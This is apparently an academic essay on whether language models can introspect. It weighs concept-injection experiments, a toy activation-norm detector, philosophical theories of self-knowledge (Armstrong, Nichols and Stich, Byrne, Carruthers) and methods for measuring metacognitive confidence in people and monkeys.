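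In August, Singh and colleagues used the bimetallic strip to make this point. The strip, found in many thermostats, consists of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so it bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. The bending and the switch explain everything the strip does, without our having to say that it represents the room as cold. According to Sprevak's review of Ramsey's book, the claim is that researchers could replace most talk of representations with talk of relays and carry on much as before. The norm detector seems to be such a relay, responding to length instead of heat.

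This standard is useful but risky for Singh and colleagues. Ramsey argued that the internal states of the neural networks of his day generally fail the challenge, while the symbols in classical programs pass it, for example when they serve as parts of a model that the system uses to solve a problem. If he is right about networks, the number that tracks how favorable a film review is may also be a relay. A meta-representation must be about another representation, so a language model might contain nothing for it to represent. Singh and colleagues need a standard under which the sentiment number is about the review but the detector's signal is not about the model.

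*Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, defends the receptor notion by restricting it to systems that people see as organisms. The restriction would explain why nobody thinks a thermostat has representations. It seems unhelpful for language models, because the content of the detector's signal would depend partly on whether we see the model as an organism, and people who disagree about introspection may disagree about that too.

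Accounts of content differ about the detector mainly because they rely on different facts about it. Fred Dretske, whose defense of receptors Ramsey considered perhaps the most sophisticated, started from information. In his strict sense, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal guarantees that it is true. The norm detector's signal guarantees that the length is above 3, but not that there was an alteration, because the second review triggers it too. This account gives a clear answer but leaves no room for false alarms, since a signal that can occur without an alteration never carried the information that there was one.

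Dretske therefore added function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire that function when learning recruits it to control behavior because of what it indicates. An engineer who installs the norm detector to catch alterations also gives it a function, though one that comes from the engineer's purpose, as a fuel gauge's does. But suppose a model develops the same circuit in ordinary training. Lindsey points out that models never undergo concept injection during training, so whatever detects it must have developed for some other purpose. If the circuit survived because long vectors tend to occur with strange text, its function is to indicate strange text. Its response to an alteration would then be a false alarm, even when the printed sentence was true.

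Training a model to report alterations, as Ferrara did in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, could give a detector the function it lacked, which is to indicate alterations. Singh and colleagues are wary of fine-tuned models because training may install a narrow mechanism for the task instead of developing a general capacity. Oddly, on a functional account, the same training makes second-order content more likely, although the content may still be narrow.

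Ruth Millikan put more weight on whatever uses the signal. Roughly, a signal represents the condition that has to hold for the user to do its job in the normal way. If later layers responded to the detector's signal by discarding the current result and recomputing it, this would normally help only when something had disturbed the computation. The signal would then represent a disturbance. In the original example, the signal only produces a sentence, and the people who use the sentence are outside the model.

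In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2021) defends an account that combines these ideas. Very roughly, a state represents what it correlates with if that correlation explains how the system came to succeed at its task. If the detector's task is to pick out altered runs, and checking vector length works because alterations lengthen vectors, then its signal represents an alteration. If the task is to predict the next word, the relevant correlation is probably with something in the text. So even the simple detector might have second-order content under Shea's account, given the right task and history.

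### How low the bar could be

Shea has also argued that animals have meta-representations in a very basic part of their learning machinery. His case concerns reward prediction errors, signals that reflect the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. *Multiple systems in macaques for tracking prediction errors and other types of surprise* describes their function, which is to raise the animal's estimate of a choice's value after a better outcome than expected and lower it after a worse one. Recordings show such signals in dopamine areas of the midbrain.

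de Font Reaulx gives the standard formula and an example. Let *V(s)* be the stored value of a situation *s*, let *r* be the reward that follows, and let *s′* be the next situation:

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s), \qquad V_{\text{new}}(s) = V_{\text{old}}(s) + \delta$$

A mouse hears a sound that has no value to it and then gets cheese worth 1. If it expects nothing further, the error δ is 1, and the sound's value rises to 1. The next time it hears the sound, the error is 0 if it gets the same cheese and −1 if it gets none.

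The signal tracks how far off the stored value was, not the cheese itself, since the same cheese produced an error of 1 on one day and 0 on the next. It changes the stored value by the same amount, and the change is right only if the value was too low or too high by that much. Shea concludes that the signal has content like "the estimate was too low by 1". The stored estimate is itself a representation of future reward, so the signal is a meta-representation.

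One could reply that the signal is about the world and means only that the cheese was better than what the sound usually brings. An experimenter could test this by resetting the stored value to 0 after many days of cheese worth 1. The next piece of cheese would be just what the mouse's history predicts, but the formula would give an error of 1. TheSignal would therefore follow the stored estimate rather than the history, which favors Shea's reading. Someone who agrees with Ramsey could still say that δ just adjusts a number, as a thermostat adjusts a furnace, without representing anything.

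If Shea is right, a program that stores one number and corrects it has second-order content, and the August definition would be much easier to satisfy than it first appears. Language models may well have something similar. Lindsey speculates that a model could check whether it meant to write a word by comparing the word with its earlier prediction, which attention could do fairly directly. Such a mismatch signal would depend on both the text and an earlier state of the model, as δ depends on both the cheese and the estimate.

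Few people would say that a mouse introspects because its brain computes δ. In the formula, δ only corrects one estimate. So either second-order content is far from sufficient for introspection, or introspection comes in degrees and computing δ involves very little of it. Singh and colleagues could accept either conclusion, but they would have to stop treating second-order content as the criterion for a demanding kind of introspection.

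### Love, and a yes-or-no question

Lindsey's definition, mentioned earlier, has four criteria in all:

- **Accuracy:** the model's description of its state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence doesn't pass through words the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact about its state internally, before or while it produces the report.

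When a model calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training, its description is accurate but not grounded. If a model infers from three of its own sentences about waves that something has made it obsessed with the sea, its description lacks internality.

Lindsey explains the need for the fourth criterion with an example. An experimenter stimulates neurons that make a model say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model had no representation of its own state before it produced the word.

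He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, a question it can't answer just by being pushed toward "love". He argues that to say "yes" when there is an injection and "no" when there isn't, the model must first have represented in some way that it was having the thought. He allows that it might represent only a property of the thought, such as its being unusual in the context. He did not look for metacognitive representations directly, which he calls an important limitation.

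We can test this argument with the norm detector. Suppose that, by default, "no" has a logit of 3 and "yes" a logit of 1. An injection that only raises the logit of "love" leaves "no" ahead of "yes", so Lindsey is right that an extra step is needed. Suppose the detector then adds five times the excess over its threshold to the logit of "yes". With (2, 3, 0.5), the excess is about 0.64, which raises the logit of "yes" to about 4.2, so the model outputs "yes". It outputs "no" with (2, −1, 0.5) because there is no excess.

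This crude version would say "yes" to any question during an injection, including whether people can breathe under water. Lindsey tested for this bias by asking unrelated questions and found none in Claude Opus 4.1. But the detector would still pass this test if its signal reached the output only when the question was about injected thoughts. Attention can restrict the signal in this way, since it routinely selects information based on the words of a question.

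So a yes-or-no question does show that there is an intermediate value between the injected concept and the answer, which in the example is the number 0.64. This leaves the earlier question about content, which is whether that number means "I am having an unusual thought" or "this vector is long." Lindsey nearly concedes this when he suggests that the real mechanism might be an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from what would be expected in that context. He adds that the detector would have to be more sophisticated than a fixed rule, because normal activations vary with the prompt.

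A detector that adjusted its expectations to the prompt would be a better candidate for second-order content than one with a fixed threshold of 3, because its signal would depend on comparing an actual state with an expected one, much as δ does. But strange text could produce the same signal, and then a yes-or-no answer would not show whether the model attributed the strangeness to its own processing or to the text.

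### Leakage and access

Ferrara sets a less demanding standard for second-order access, which he distinguishes from first-order leakage. The push toward "love" is leakage, while access requires one part of the computation to use the state of another. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* defines access minimally, so even a learned association counts if the report carries the right information. Ferrara states that anything richer would need further evidence, and that he is measuring a flow of information, not self-awareness.

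He proposes to estimate how much of a model's success comes from leakage by varying the strength of the alteration. Let $\bar{m}$ be the average detection margin, which is how much more often the model reports a change when there is one than when there isn't. Let *m*₀ be the margin that remains as the alteration's effect on the model's next-word probabilities shrinks toward zero. The share due to leakage is then

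$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{m_0}{\bar{m}}$$

If the average margin is 0.40 and 0.10 remains, λ is 0.75, so three quarters of the success is leakage. If the model still detects an alteration that has no visible effect, it can't be doing so by reading its own damaged output.

The norm detector does very well on this test. Adding 4 to the second number leaves the sentiment head's probability at 0.88, because the head reads only the first. The detector still fires, because the length exceeds the threshold. It has access in the minimal sense, since length summarizes another part's state. But Singh and colleagues use this same rule to show how a system can detect alterations without representing them. Evidence of access in Ferrara's sense is therefore not evidence of second-order content in Singh and colleagues' sense, although both use the word "second-order".

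Ferrara also notes that an alteration still active when the model reads the question may change how the model encodes it, so that the model answers a slightly different question. This mechanism is distinct from both leakage and access. An experimenter can rule it out by removing the alteration just before the question. A norm detector that checks only the current vector would then find nothing, but one that had stored its signal at an earlier position could still inform the answer. Storing the signal makes it more useful to the rest of the model but does not determine what it represents.

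### Three marks of better evidence

There is no direct test for content, so Singh and colleagues suggest three signs that would strengthen the case for it. None would be conclusive, but each can be tested with an experiment that the norm detector, as described, would fail.

First, reports should generalize in a way that fits their supposed content. A signal that means "something altered my processing" should respond to many kinds of alteration, including ones that don't change the length of the hidden-state vector. Experimenters could choose a model's prompt and settings using added vectors only, then test the model on states they had set to zero, scaled down or replaced with states from another text. The norm detector would miss the first two, and would catch a replacement only if the new vector was long. Reports should also miss changes that the supposed mechanism cannot detect. A monitor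 that reads layer 10 cannot detect a change at layer 20 in the same forward pass, so a correct "yes" there would mean that something else had detected it.

They also look for later computation that uses the signal as information about the model's processing. Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59. In some runs an experimenter disturbs its hidden states during the addition, and in others the question contains a misprint, such as "36 + 5g". A model that can tell these problems apart should redo the sum after a disturbance and ask the user what they meant after a misprint. The experimenter could then activate the suspected signal by itself in a run where nothing has gone wrong. If the signal means that the processing is faulty, the model should recheck the sum even though it was already right.

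An engineer could make the norm detector pass a simple version of this test by connecting it to a routine that redoes sums. More varied uses would be harder to imitate with a single connection. Ward (2026) proposes that a directive state, one that specifies what a system is to bring about, is a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviors. The suspected signal also has a descriptive side, so the proposal may not apply exactly. Still, it would be some evidence of a second-order computation if the same signal led the model to redo the sum when it had time, use a calculator when one was available, and express less confidence when it could do neither.

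The remaining mark is that the computation distinguishes what it detects from the sign it uses to detect it. Any monitor needs some sign, and a vector's length could be a good sign of alteration. A doctor who takes a fast pulse as a sign of fever will disregard it on learning that the patient has just run upstairs, and will look for other signs. Suppose that text in capital letters naturally produces long vectors, and that after several false alarms experimenters tell a model that nobody altered its activations on those trials. If the model used length as evidence of alteration, it should start to discount length for text in capitals, find another way to detect alterations there, and keep relying on length elsewhere. The norm detector would still report every vector longer than 3, including those produced by text in capitals.

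Any monitor could pass this last test only up to a point. Singh and colleagues noted in May that some prompts will very likely produce hidden states similar to those an injection produces. If all the states available to the monitor were the same in both cases, it could not tell an alteration from a strange text. A fair test would therefore use only pairs of cases that a probe can tell apart using the model's hidden states.

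## Whether human introspection would pass the same test

Singh and colleagues ask for evidence that something in a model represents the model's own states. It isn't obvious that people would meet this standard, because philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. Some think people have an inner monitor, while others explain self-knowledge without one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists six conditions for a process to count as introspective. Philosophers dispute the last three, but few would drop any of the first three. The table applies all six to the head that reads the third number in the film-review example.

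| Condition | What it requires | Does the head meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentality | The process produces judgments about mental states | Only if the third number is a mental state and the output is a judgment |
| First person | It works only on one's own mind | Yes, since it is connected to one model |
| Temporal proximity | It concerns present or very recent states | Yes, since it reads the current forward pass |
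| Directness | It doesn't infer the state from evidence about the outside world | Yes |
| Detection | The state already exists and causes the judgment | Yes |
| Effort | It takes a special act of reflection | No, since it runs on every text |

The head does well on conditions that philosophers dispute, but it does worst on the mentality condition, which they agree on. The sentiment head that prints "I represent this review as favorable" does somewhat better, since the number it reads at least plays a recognizable role. It is harder to settle whether the printed words express a judgment, and theories of self-knowledge differ over what that would require.

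### Inner sense and higher-order thought

Locke and Kant described an inner sense through which people perceive their own minds somewhat as they perceive objects. David Armstrong gave the idea its modern form in 1968, when he called introspection a "self-scanning process in the brain", and William Lycan later developed it. Armstrong stressed that a pain and the awareness of it are distinct states. The pain normally causes the awareness, but either could occur alone.

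Any readout meets this requirement. The third number, 0.5, causes the head's output, 0.62, and an experimenter could cut the connection and leave both parts in place. Armstrong also seems to have thought of scanning as quick, simple and largely independent of other thinking, which describes a single multiplication fairly well. The head falls short because Armstrong's scanner makes a person aware of the pain, whereas nothing in the example is aware of the third number. A separate scanner is therefore easy to build, but it is hard to say what makes its output awareness of anything.

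In David Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought that they are in that state, and the thought doesn't seem to them to rest on inference. These higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, and introspection happens only when the person becomes conscious of the higher-order thought as well. A bare readout doesn't meet even the first condition, because nothing in it has the content "I am in this state". A model with the meta-representation that Singh and colleagues are looking for would come closer, but to introspect in Rosenthal's sense it would also have to be conscious of that meta-representation.

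### Putting "I believe that" in front

*Reading One's Own Mind* (Nichols and Stich, 2004) describes a monitor in enough detail to compare with a readout. They assume that believing something means having a representation of it in a "Belief Box", which stands for a functional role and not a place in the brain. Suppose someone believes that Socrates was an Athenian. A Monitoring Mechanism copies the representation, embeds the copy in "I believe that ___", and puts the result in the Belief Box. The person now believes that they believe that Socrates was an Athenian. Similar steps produce beliefs about desires and intentions.

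Nichols and Stich call the Monitoring Mechanism "trivial to implement", yet Singh and colleagues group it with Armstrong's scanner among the theories behind their demanding notion of introspection. The mechanism is very similar to the sentiment head with a wrapper, but it differs in two ways. It works on any belief, whereas the head reads one number. Its output also joins the person's other beliefs, where reasoning can use it. The head's printed sentence does return to the model, but as text, just as it would if a user had typed it.

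The wrapper "I believe that" doesn't have meaning by itself either. Nichols and Stich think the mechanism works in young children before they can reason much about minds. Some philosophers would object that a child's early representation can't yet mean "I believe that p", because the child can infer so little from it. Nichols and Stich concede this, and suggest that the mechanism could at first produce "I *bel* that p", where "bel" is a placeholder that comes to mean "believe" as the child learns what follows from having a belief. If they are right, the mechanism can stay the same while its output acquires second-order content from the rest of the mind. Someone who examined only the circuit that produces a model's reports could then miss what made them second-order.

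Alvin Goldman objected that the theory leaves out the hard part, which is how to tell that a representation is a belief and not a desire. A representation is a belief because of its causes and the effects it would have, and a mechanism that only copies the representation can't detect those. Language models raise the same problem. A model's hidden states might encode "London" because the model accepts that George Auriol worked there, because the user asserted it, or because the model is considering the idea before rejecting it. A readout that detects "London" gets the content right in all three cases. A monitor of beliefs would also have to distinguish the cases, so testing whether a readout can do that is better than testing only whether it identifies the city.

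Nichols and Stich also appeal to dissociations. They argue that autistic people can have trouble theorizing about minds while reporting their own mental states well, and that people with schizophrenia can show the reverse pattern. If this evidence holds up, it shows that monitoring oneself is separate from theorizing about minds in general. Singh and colleagues want a different dissociation, between doing a task and reporting on it.

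### Looking at the world instead

In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Alex Byrne defends an account with no monitor at all. He starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the same things as if they had asked whether there will be one. You consider armies and alliances, not your own mind. Byrne treats the last step as an inference:

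$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

Anyone who infers "I believe that *p*" from *p* reaches a true conclusion, because they must already believe *p* to make the inference. This holds even if *p* is false. A man who believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so can still correctly conclude that he believes it. The inference still looks terrible as an argument, since plenty of things are true that a given person doesn't believe.

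Byrne distinguishes two features of self-knowledge that this explains. People have *privileged* access, meaning that their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other minds. They also have *peculiar* access, meaning that they use a method that works only on themselves. Someone who infers from *p* that André believes *p*, for example, will often be wrong. What Singh and colleagues call privileged access is closer to Byrne's peculiar access, since it concerns what an outsider can't get at rather than reliability.

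Byrne's account reverses the ranking of the two heads. The sentiment head already outputs a verdict about the world, and adding "I judge that" turns the verdict into a report on the model. If an experimenter changes the first number from 2 to −2, the head will print "I judge this review to be unfavorable", which is wrong about the review but right about the model, as in the fortune-teller example. The head that reads the third number can't work this way, because that number corresponds to nothing in the review that the model could evaluate instead. For Byrne, then, the sentiment head has most of what self-knowledge requires, but it would still need a concept of belief, and the model would have to believe the verdict.

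If Byrne is right, a woman who correctly reports that she believes it will rain does so by looking at the sky or remembering a forecast. Her conclusion has second-order content because it is about her own belief. But no part of her has inspected that belief, and a search of her brain for a monitor would find none.

Critics have pointed out that someone who wants to know what they believe *now* shouldn't investigate the facts again, because that might change their mind. Byrne replies that people often just recall the fact. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* argues that the method of consulting the facts still fails to explain privileged access to beliefs. The critics' worry seems more serious for a language model asked about an earlier answer. If it works the question out again, it may report the new answer instead of the state that produced the old one.

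### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own beliefs and desires much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. People can report what they are thinking while sitting still, which is a problem for the crudest form of this view, in which behavior is the only evidence. Carruthers avoids the problem by allowing that people have direct access to their inner speech and mental images, which then serve as evidence about their beliefs and desires.

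Some of the support comes from a task in which a child opens a candy box and finds pencils. Children under about four tend to say that someone who hasn't looked inside will expect pencils. The psychologist Alison Gopnik found that they do no better at reporting their own past false beliefs, even when they have only just learned the truth. She concluded that children use the same theory of mind to understand themselves and others. Nichols and Stich dispute how far the parallel extends to other mental states.

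The best-known evidence about adults is Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review of how people explain their own behavior. Shoppers choosing a pair of stockings were influenced by its position on the table, but didn't know this and denied it when the researchers suggested it. People who heard that a job applicant had spilled coffee didn't realize how much this affected their rating of the applicant's flexibility. In another study, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo that they thought would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. Most denied that the pill had made any difference.

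Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations closely matched those of outside observers who had only a description of the situation. Singh and colleagues make much the same comparison with their input-only baseline. A match alone would show only that people didn't need inner access to give these explanations. But the explanations were also wrong about the actual causes, which is fairly good evidence that people weren't using inner access.

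Nisbett and Wilson denied only that people have access to the *processes* behind their attitudes and behavior. They thought people can know the attitudes themselves, and their current sensations, with "near certainty". Nichols and Stich make a similar distinction. On their theory, the shoppers detected their own mental states correctly but reasoned badly about cause and effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on a question about process when it added 36 and 59 and then described steps it hadn't used. People fail on such questions too, so this kind of failure doesn't show that a model lacks the self-knowledge people have.

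### How far the objection reaches

Singh and colleagues limit their objection to the claim that models have "a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states". They set aside the views of Byrne and Carruthers as a weaker notion of introspection that is easier to satisfy. They need this restriction because, if Byrne or Carruthers is right, much human self-knowledge involves no dedicated monitor and would fail the same test. This worry is more specific than the general one that the argument proves too much, because it depends on how people actually know their minds.

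Even on the weaker views, a bare readout doesn't count as introspection. Byrne requires answering a question about the world and Carruthers requires interpreting evidence, but the head that reads the third number does neither. A model that reads through its own written reasoning to work out which option it prefers fits Carruthers's account better, although anyone with the transcript could do the same, whereas nobody else can hear a person's inner speech.

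Singh and colleagues justify holding models to the stronger standard by pointing to phrases like "introspective awareness". Few readers will take such a phrase to mean that a model thought about the question and put "I believe" in front of the answer. This standard seems fair to apply to Lindsey, who uses the phrase and whose definition requires a metacognitive representation. The argument has less force against Comșa and Shanahan, who say that their definition is lightweight. It also doesn't show that the stronger reading is true of people. Readers may expect a model to have an inner eye because they wrongly think they have one themselves.

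The question may not have a single answer even for people. Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, thinks that introspective judgments come from a shifting mixture of processes, none of which is introspection proper. He still counts a judgment as introspective only if the person is trying to judge their current or very recent experience and the process is fairly directly sensitive to that experience. A bare readout is sensitive to the model's hidden states but involves no attempt to reach a judgment about them.

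### Whose state it is

Some philosophers think the debate about mechanisms misses what matters. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection needs a subject who lasts long enough to do it. She follows Derek Parfit in holding that a person's survival consists in the right causal links between earlier and later psychological states, such as memories and lasting intentions. A chatbot, she argues, has only a transcript that the software feeds back to it at each turn. Its detailed descriptions of an inner life don't show that there is a subject, because a novelist can write an equally detailed diary for a fictional character.

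The bare readout fails this test, but the most elaborate self-monitor in the same model would fail it too, so the test can't distinguish between them. Zakharova's description of the model may also be too simple. While writing a reply, a transformer can attend to its hidden states at earlier positions as well as to the words, and concept injection can add content to those states that isn't in the words. This attention to earlier states is an internal causal link, although probably a much more limited one than Parfit had in mind.

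Zakharova offers a second argument for anyone who thinks a momentary subject could introspect. Someone who feels hungry may be mistaken about whether the feeling is hunger, but it makes no sense for them to wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Sydney Shoemaker argued that it arises because people don't identify themselves as the owner of the feeling in the first place. Evans attributed it to the kind of information involved, which can only be about oneself. When a model judges its sampling temperature from a sentence about elephants, the information is public and could just as easily be about another model. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song and colleagues ran that comparison and found that models had no advantage with their own text.

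This requirement rules out the temperature reports but not the bare readout. The head that reads the third number is connected to only one model, so in normal operation its output can't describe another model's state. If an experimenter copied in a vector from a second model, the output would describe the wrong system. But Evans allowed for similar cases in people, such as someone who seems to remember events from another person's past, and held that this isn't real memory. If Carruthers is right that people infer their own desires from their behavior, human introspection may not meet the requirement either, because a person could in principle mistake somebody else's behavior for their own.

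Zakharova's final argument is against purely functional definitions. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that can guide its ongoing behavior. Zakharova compares this to a smart heating system whose thermostats share readings, adjust each room and message the owner. The mechanism could be the same in both cases even if room temperatures aren't mental states, because Kammerer and Frankish don't require a system to represent its states *as* mental. The bare readout fails their definition because nothing uses its output and because the third number probably isn't a mental state. An engineer could fix the first problem by connecting the readout to a routine that rereads the review whenever the number is high, and might fix the second by having the readout use the sentiment number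 instead. Zakharova is right that this makes introspection too easy to achieve, but her own two requirements don't identify what is still missing.

### Self-ascription and arbitrary actions

Ackerman, who has tested models for introspection with games, defines introspection by what a system represents and what it can do with the representation. He proposes that an introspective state includes an "I" that has an attitude, such as believing or wanting, toward a concept active in the system. This state must be true and closely connected to the state it describes. The system must also build it on the spot, so recalling a stored sentence such as "I am fairly sure I know where the dish is" doesn't count.

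He borrows a method from research on animals and has the model act on its state through a response whose meaning the experimenter has just made up. He doesn't ask models to describe themselves, because they were trained on so many human self-descriptions that they can produce convincing ones from memory. For example, a model might see a question and choose either to answer, which wins or loses a point, or to pass by writing an arbitrary token. A model that can tell when it is unsure should pass on the questions it would get wrong.

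A bare readout doesn't fit the definition, since it has no "I" and no attitude, but it could pass the test. The labels 0 and 1 in Ji-An and colleagues' experiments were arbitrary too, and the film-review example showed how a model could learn to attach such labels to a number by averaging. It could attach "pass" to a low value of some internal signal in the same way. Ackerman accepts that a model might succeed at any one game without introspection, and recommends using many different games. That would help rule out a fixed connection between one number and one response. But even many games may not show that the model represents the uncertain party as itself, because "pass when the signal is low" is a good policy whether or not the signal is about anyone.

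Ackerman also originally required introspection to happen without any output, which in a transformer means within a single forward pass. He defended this by imagining someone who, when asked whether they know where the dish is, says aloud that it is in the cupboard and only then concludes that they must know. He was reluctant to call that introspection, though he has since leaned toward dropping the requirement. On Byrne's account, everyone finds out what they believe this way, and the person in the example is just doing it out loud.

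## Confidence as a test case

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long had a similar problem with reports of confidence. When someone says they are 80% sure that the dots on a screen are drifting left, they are reporting on their own judgment. On a first-order account, the report just expresses the strength of the evidence that led to the judgment. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the judgment. The two accounts differ on where the report comes from, not on what any internal state is about, so evidence for a second-order account may not be enough to establish second-order computation in the sense Singh and colleagues later used.

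### Scoring confidence

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish two kinds of performance. Type 1 performance is how well someone tells states of the world apart, such as left and right drift. Type 2 performance is how well their confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose someone makes 100 judgments and rates each as high or low confidence:

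| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 15 |

They gave high confidence to 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher rating 70% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure, 0.70, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

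Simpler measures, such as the correlation between confidence and accuracy, reflect bias as well as this sensitivity. A modest person might report low confidence in every answer, which would hide any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is much less affected by bias, but it still depends on type 1 performance. Someone who guesses at random can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are correct only by chance.

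Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a measure called meta-*d′* in 2012 to deal with this. The ordinary *d′* is the distance between the average evidence for the two states, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the evidence averages +1 for one state and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, then *d′* is 2 and the best possible chooser is right 84% of the time. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* at which an ideal rater would produce the confidence ratings the person gave. If meta-*d′* is 1.4, the person's efficiency is 1.4/2, or 0.7, so about 30% of the evidence behind the choices did not reach the ratings.

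Even this correction may be incomplete. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and found that many depend strongly on task performance. A more capable language model could therefore get a better type 2 score than a weaker one without being any better at monitoring itself.

A high score also doesn't show that any monitoring is happening, because a plain, lossless readout of the decision evidence has an efficiency of 1.

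### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out what each account predicts. Let the truth be +1 or −1, with equal probability, and let the evidence *x* be the truth plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

When *x* is 0.5, the probability of +1 is therefore 0.73. A system that chooses by the sign of *x* picks +1, and if it rates its confidence from the same *x*, its confidence is also 0.73. If *x* were −0.5, it would pick −1 with the same confidence. Its confidence can fall to 0.5 but no lower, because evidence that favored the other option would have changed its choice.

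Suppose a second, independent sample arrives after the choice and its value is −1.5. The two samples add up to −1, so the probability that the choice was right falls to 0.12. The system can now conclude that it made a mistake. People often recognize their own mistakes in fast laboratory tasks, sometimes so quickly that an electrical signal associated with errors appears on the scalp around the time they respond.

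This signature is informative because noise alone can't produce it. Suppose confidence comes from a noisy copy of the decision evidence. The copy will sometimes be negative after a choice of +1, and the system will report an error. But the original evidence was positive whenever the system chose +1, so the choice was still more likely right than wrong, and most of the reported errors would be false alarms. If most of the choices that someone flags as errors are wrong, their reports must draw on information that the choice did not use.

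However, the extra information may only be more information about the world. In the example, a system that keeps watching the dots and adds up the evidence will reach 0.12 without evaluating its decision. It only has to compare the dots' probable direction with the button it pressed. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. It explains how a first-order system could use late evidence to imitate a second-order one.

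In their second-order model, the part of the system that rates confidence doesn't have the first sample. It has the second sample and knows which action the system took. It also knows how reliable the system's choices are, so it can treat the action as a clue to what the first sample was. A choice of +1 is 5.3 times as likely when the truth is +1 as when it is −1 (84% against 16%). Here are the three kinds of confidence after a choice of +1 based on evidence of 0.5:

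| Second sample | From the first sample only | From both samples | From the second sample and the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The last column is always higher than the one before it because the action shows only that the first sample was positive, not that it was a weak 0.5. The bottom row also gives a way to test the model. A rater whose own sample is 0 cannot tell which answer is right before the action, and the action alone raises its confidence to 0.84. A system that already has both samples learns nothing from its own action.

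Some evidence suggests that people use their actions in this way. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment in which participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. As the model predicts, participants' confidence separated right from wrong answers better when they reported it after deciding than before. The model also predicts lower confidence after a decision, and confidence was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two further experiments. Metacognitive efficiency rose in both when people could use information about their own action, but overall confidence fell in only one.

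Fleming and Daw's second-order rater seems to come closer to what Singh and colleagues want, because it infers something about the state of the decider. But when the samples are independent, the rater only has to double the second sample, add 1.67 if the system chose +1, and convert the result into a probability. A circuit could learn to add 1.67 without representing any decider. Fleming and Daw also point out that a person would use the same computation to judge somebody else's choices. If people do work this way, Carruthers's view that they interpret themselves is a better fit than the view that they have an inner sense.

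### Damage to confidence alone

Neuroscientists also look for cases in which people's confidence doesn't match their performance. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can do well above chance on some visual tasks while having little idea which of their answers are right. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviews evidence that the accuracy of people's confidence varies separately from their performance, and that judgments about past performance depend on the lateral prefrontal cortex.

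Brain damage can impair some judgments about oneself and spare others. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, found that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex were worse at judging their own perceptual decisions but not their own memories. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that damage to a different prefrontal area affected macaques' judgments about memory, but damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, did not. People may therefore have several monitors, or several readouts, rather than the single one that theories of inner sense usually suggest.

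These findings show that confidence depends on brain tissue that the task doesn't require, but they don't show that this tissue represents the decision. Damage to a pathway that only carries the decision evidence to the systems that produce the report would have the same effect. Maniscalco and Lau found that a model in which confidence comes from a noisy copy of the decision evidence fitted people's ratings better than models with two parallel streams of evidence.

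In the May version of their paper, Singh and colleagues describe a right answer with badly calibrated confidence as a characteristic failure of second-order processing. The same caution applies to this sign, because a first-order readout can fail in this way too. If the readout multiplies the evidence by 4 instead of the 2 in the formula above, evidence of 0.5 still leads to the same choice, but the system reports confidence of 0.88 when it should report 0.73.

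### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't say how confident they are, so experimenters give them a way to act on it. In 2001, Robert Hampton published an experiment in which rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others to earn a favorite food. On some trials they could decline the test in return for a food they liked less.

*Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were right more often when they chose to take the test than when they had no choice. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. It will get 70% of compulsory tests right. If it declined tests at random, it would also get 70% right on those it chose to take, but if it declined whenever it had forgotten, it would get them all right. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, which studies an Arctic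 fox and reviews this work, reports that Hampton's monkeys also declined more tests after long delays. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews later experiments in which monkeys tended to decline when the experimenters had shown them no picture to remember.

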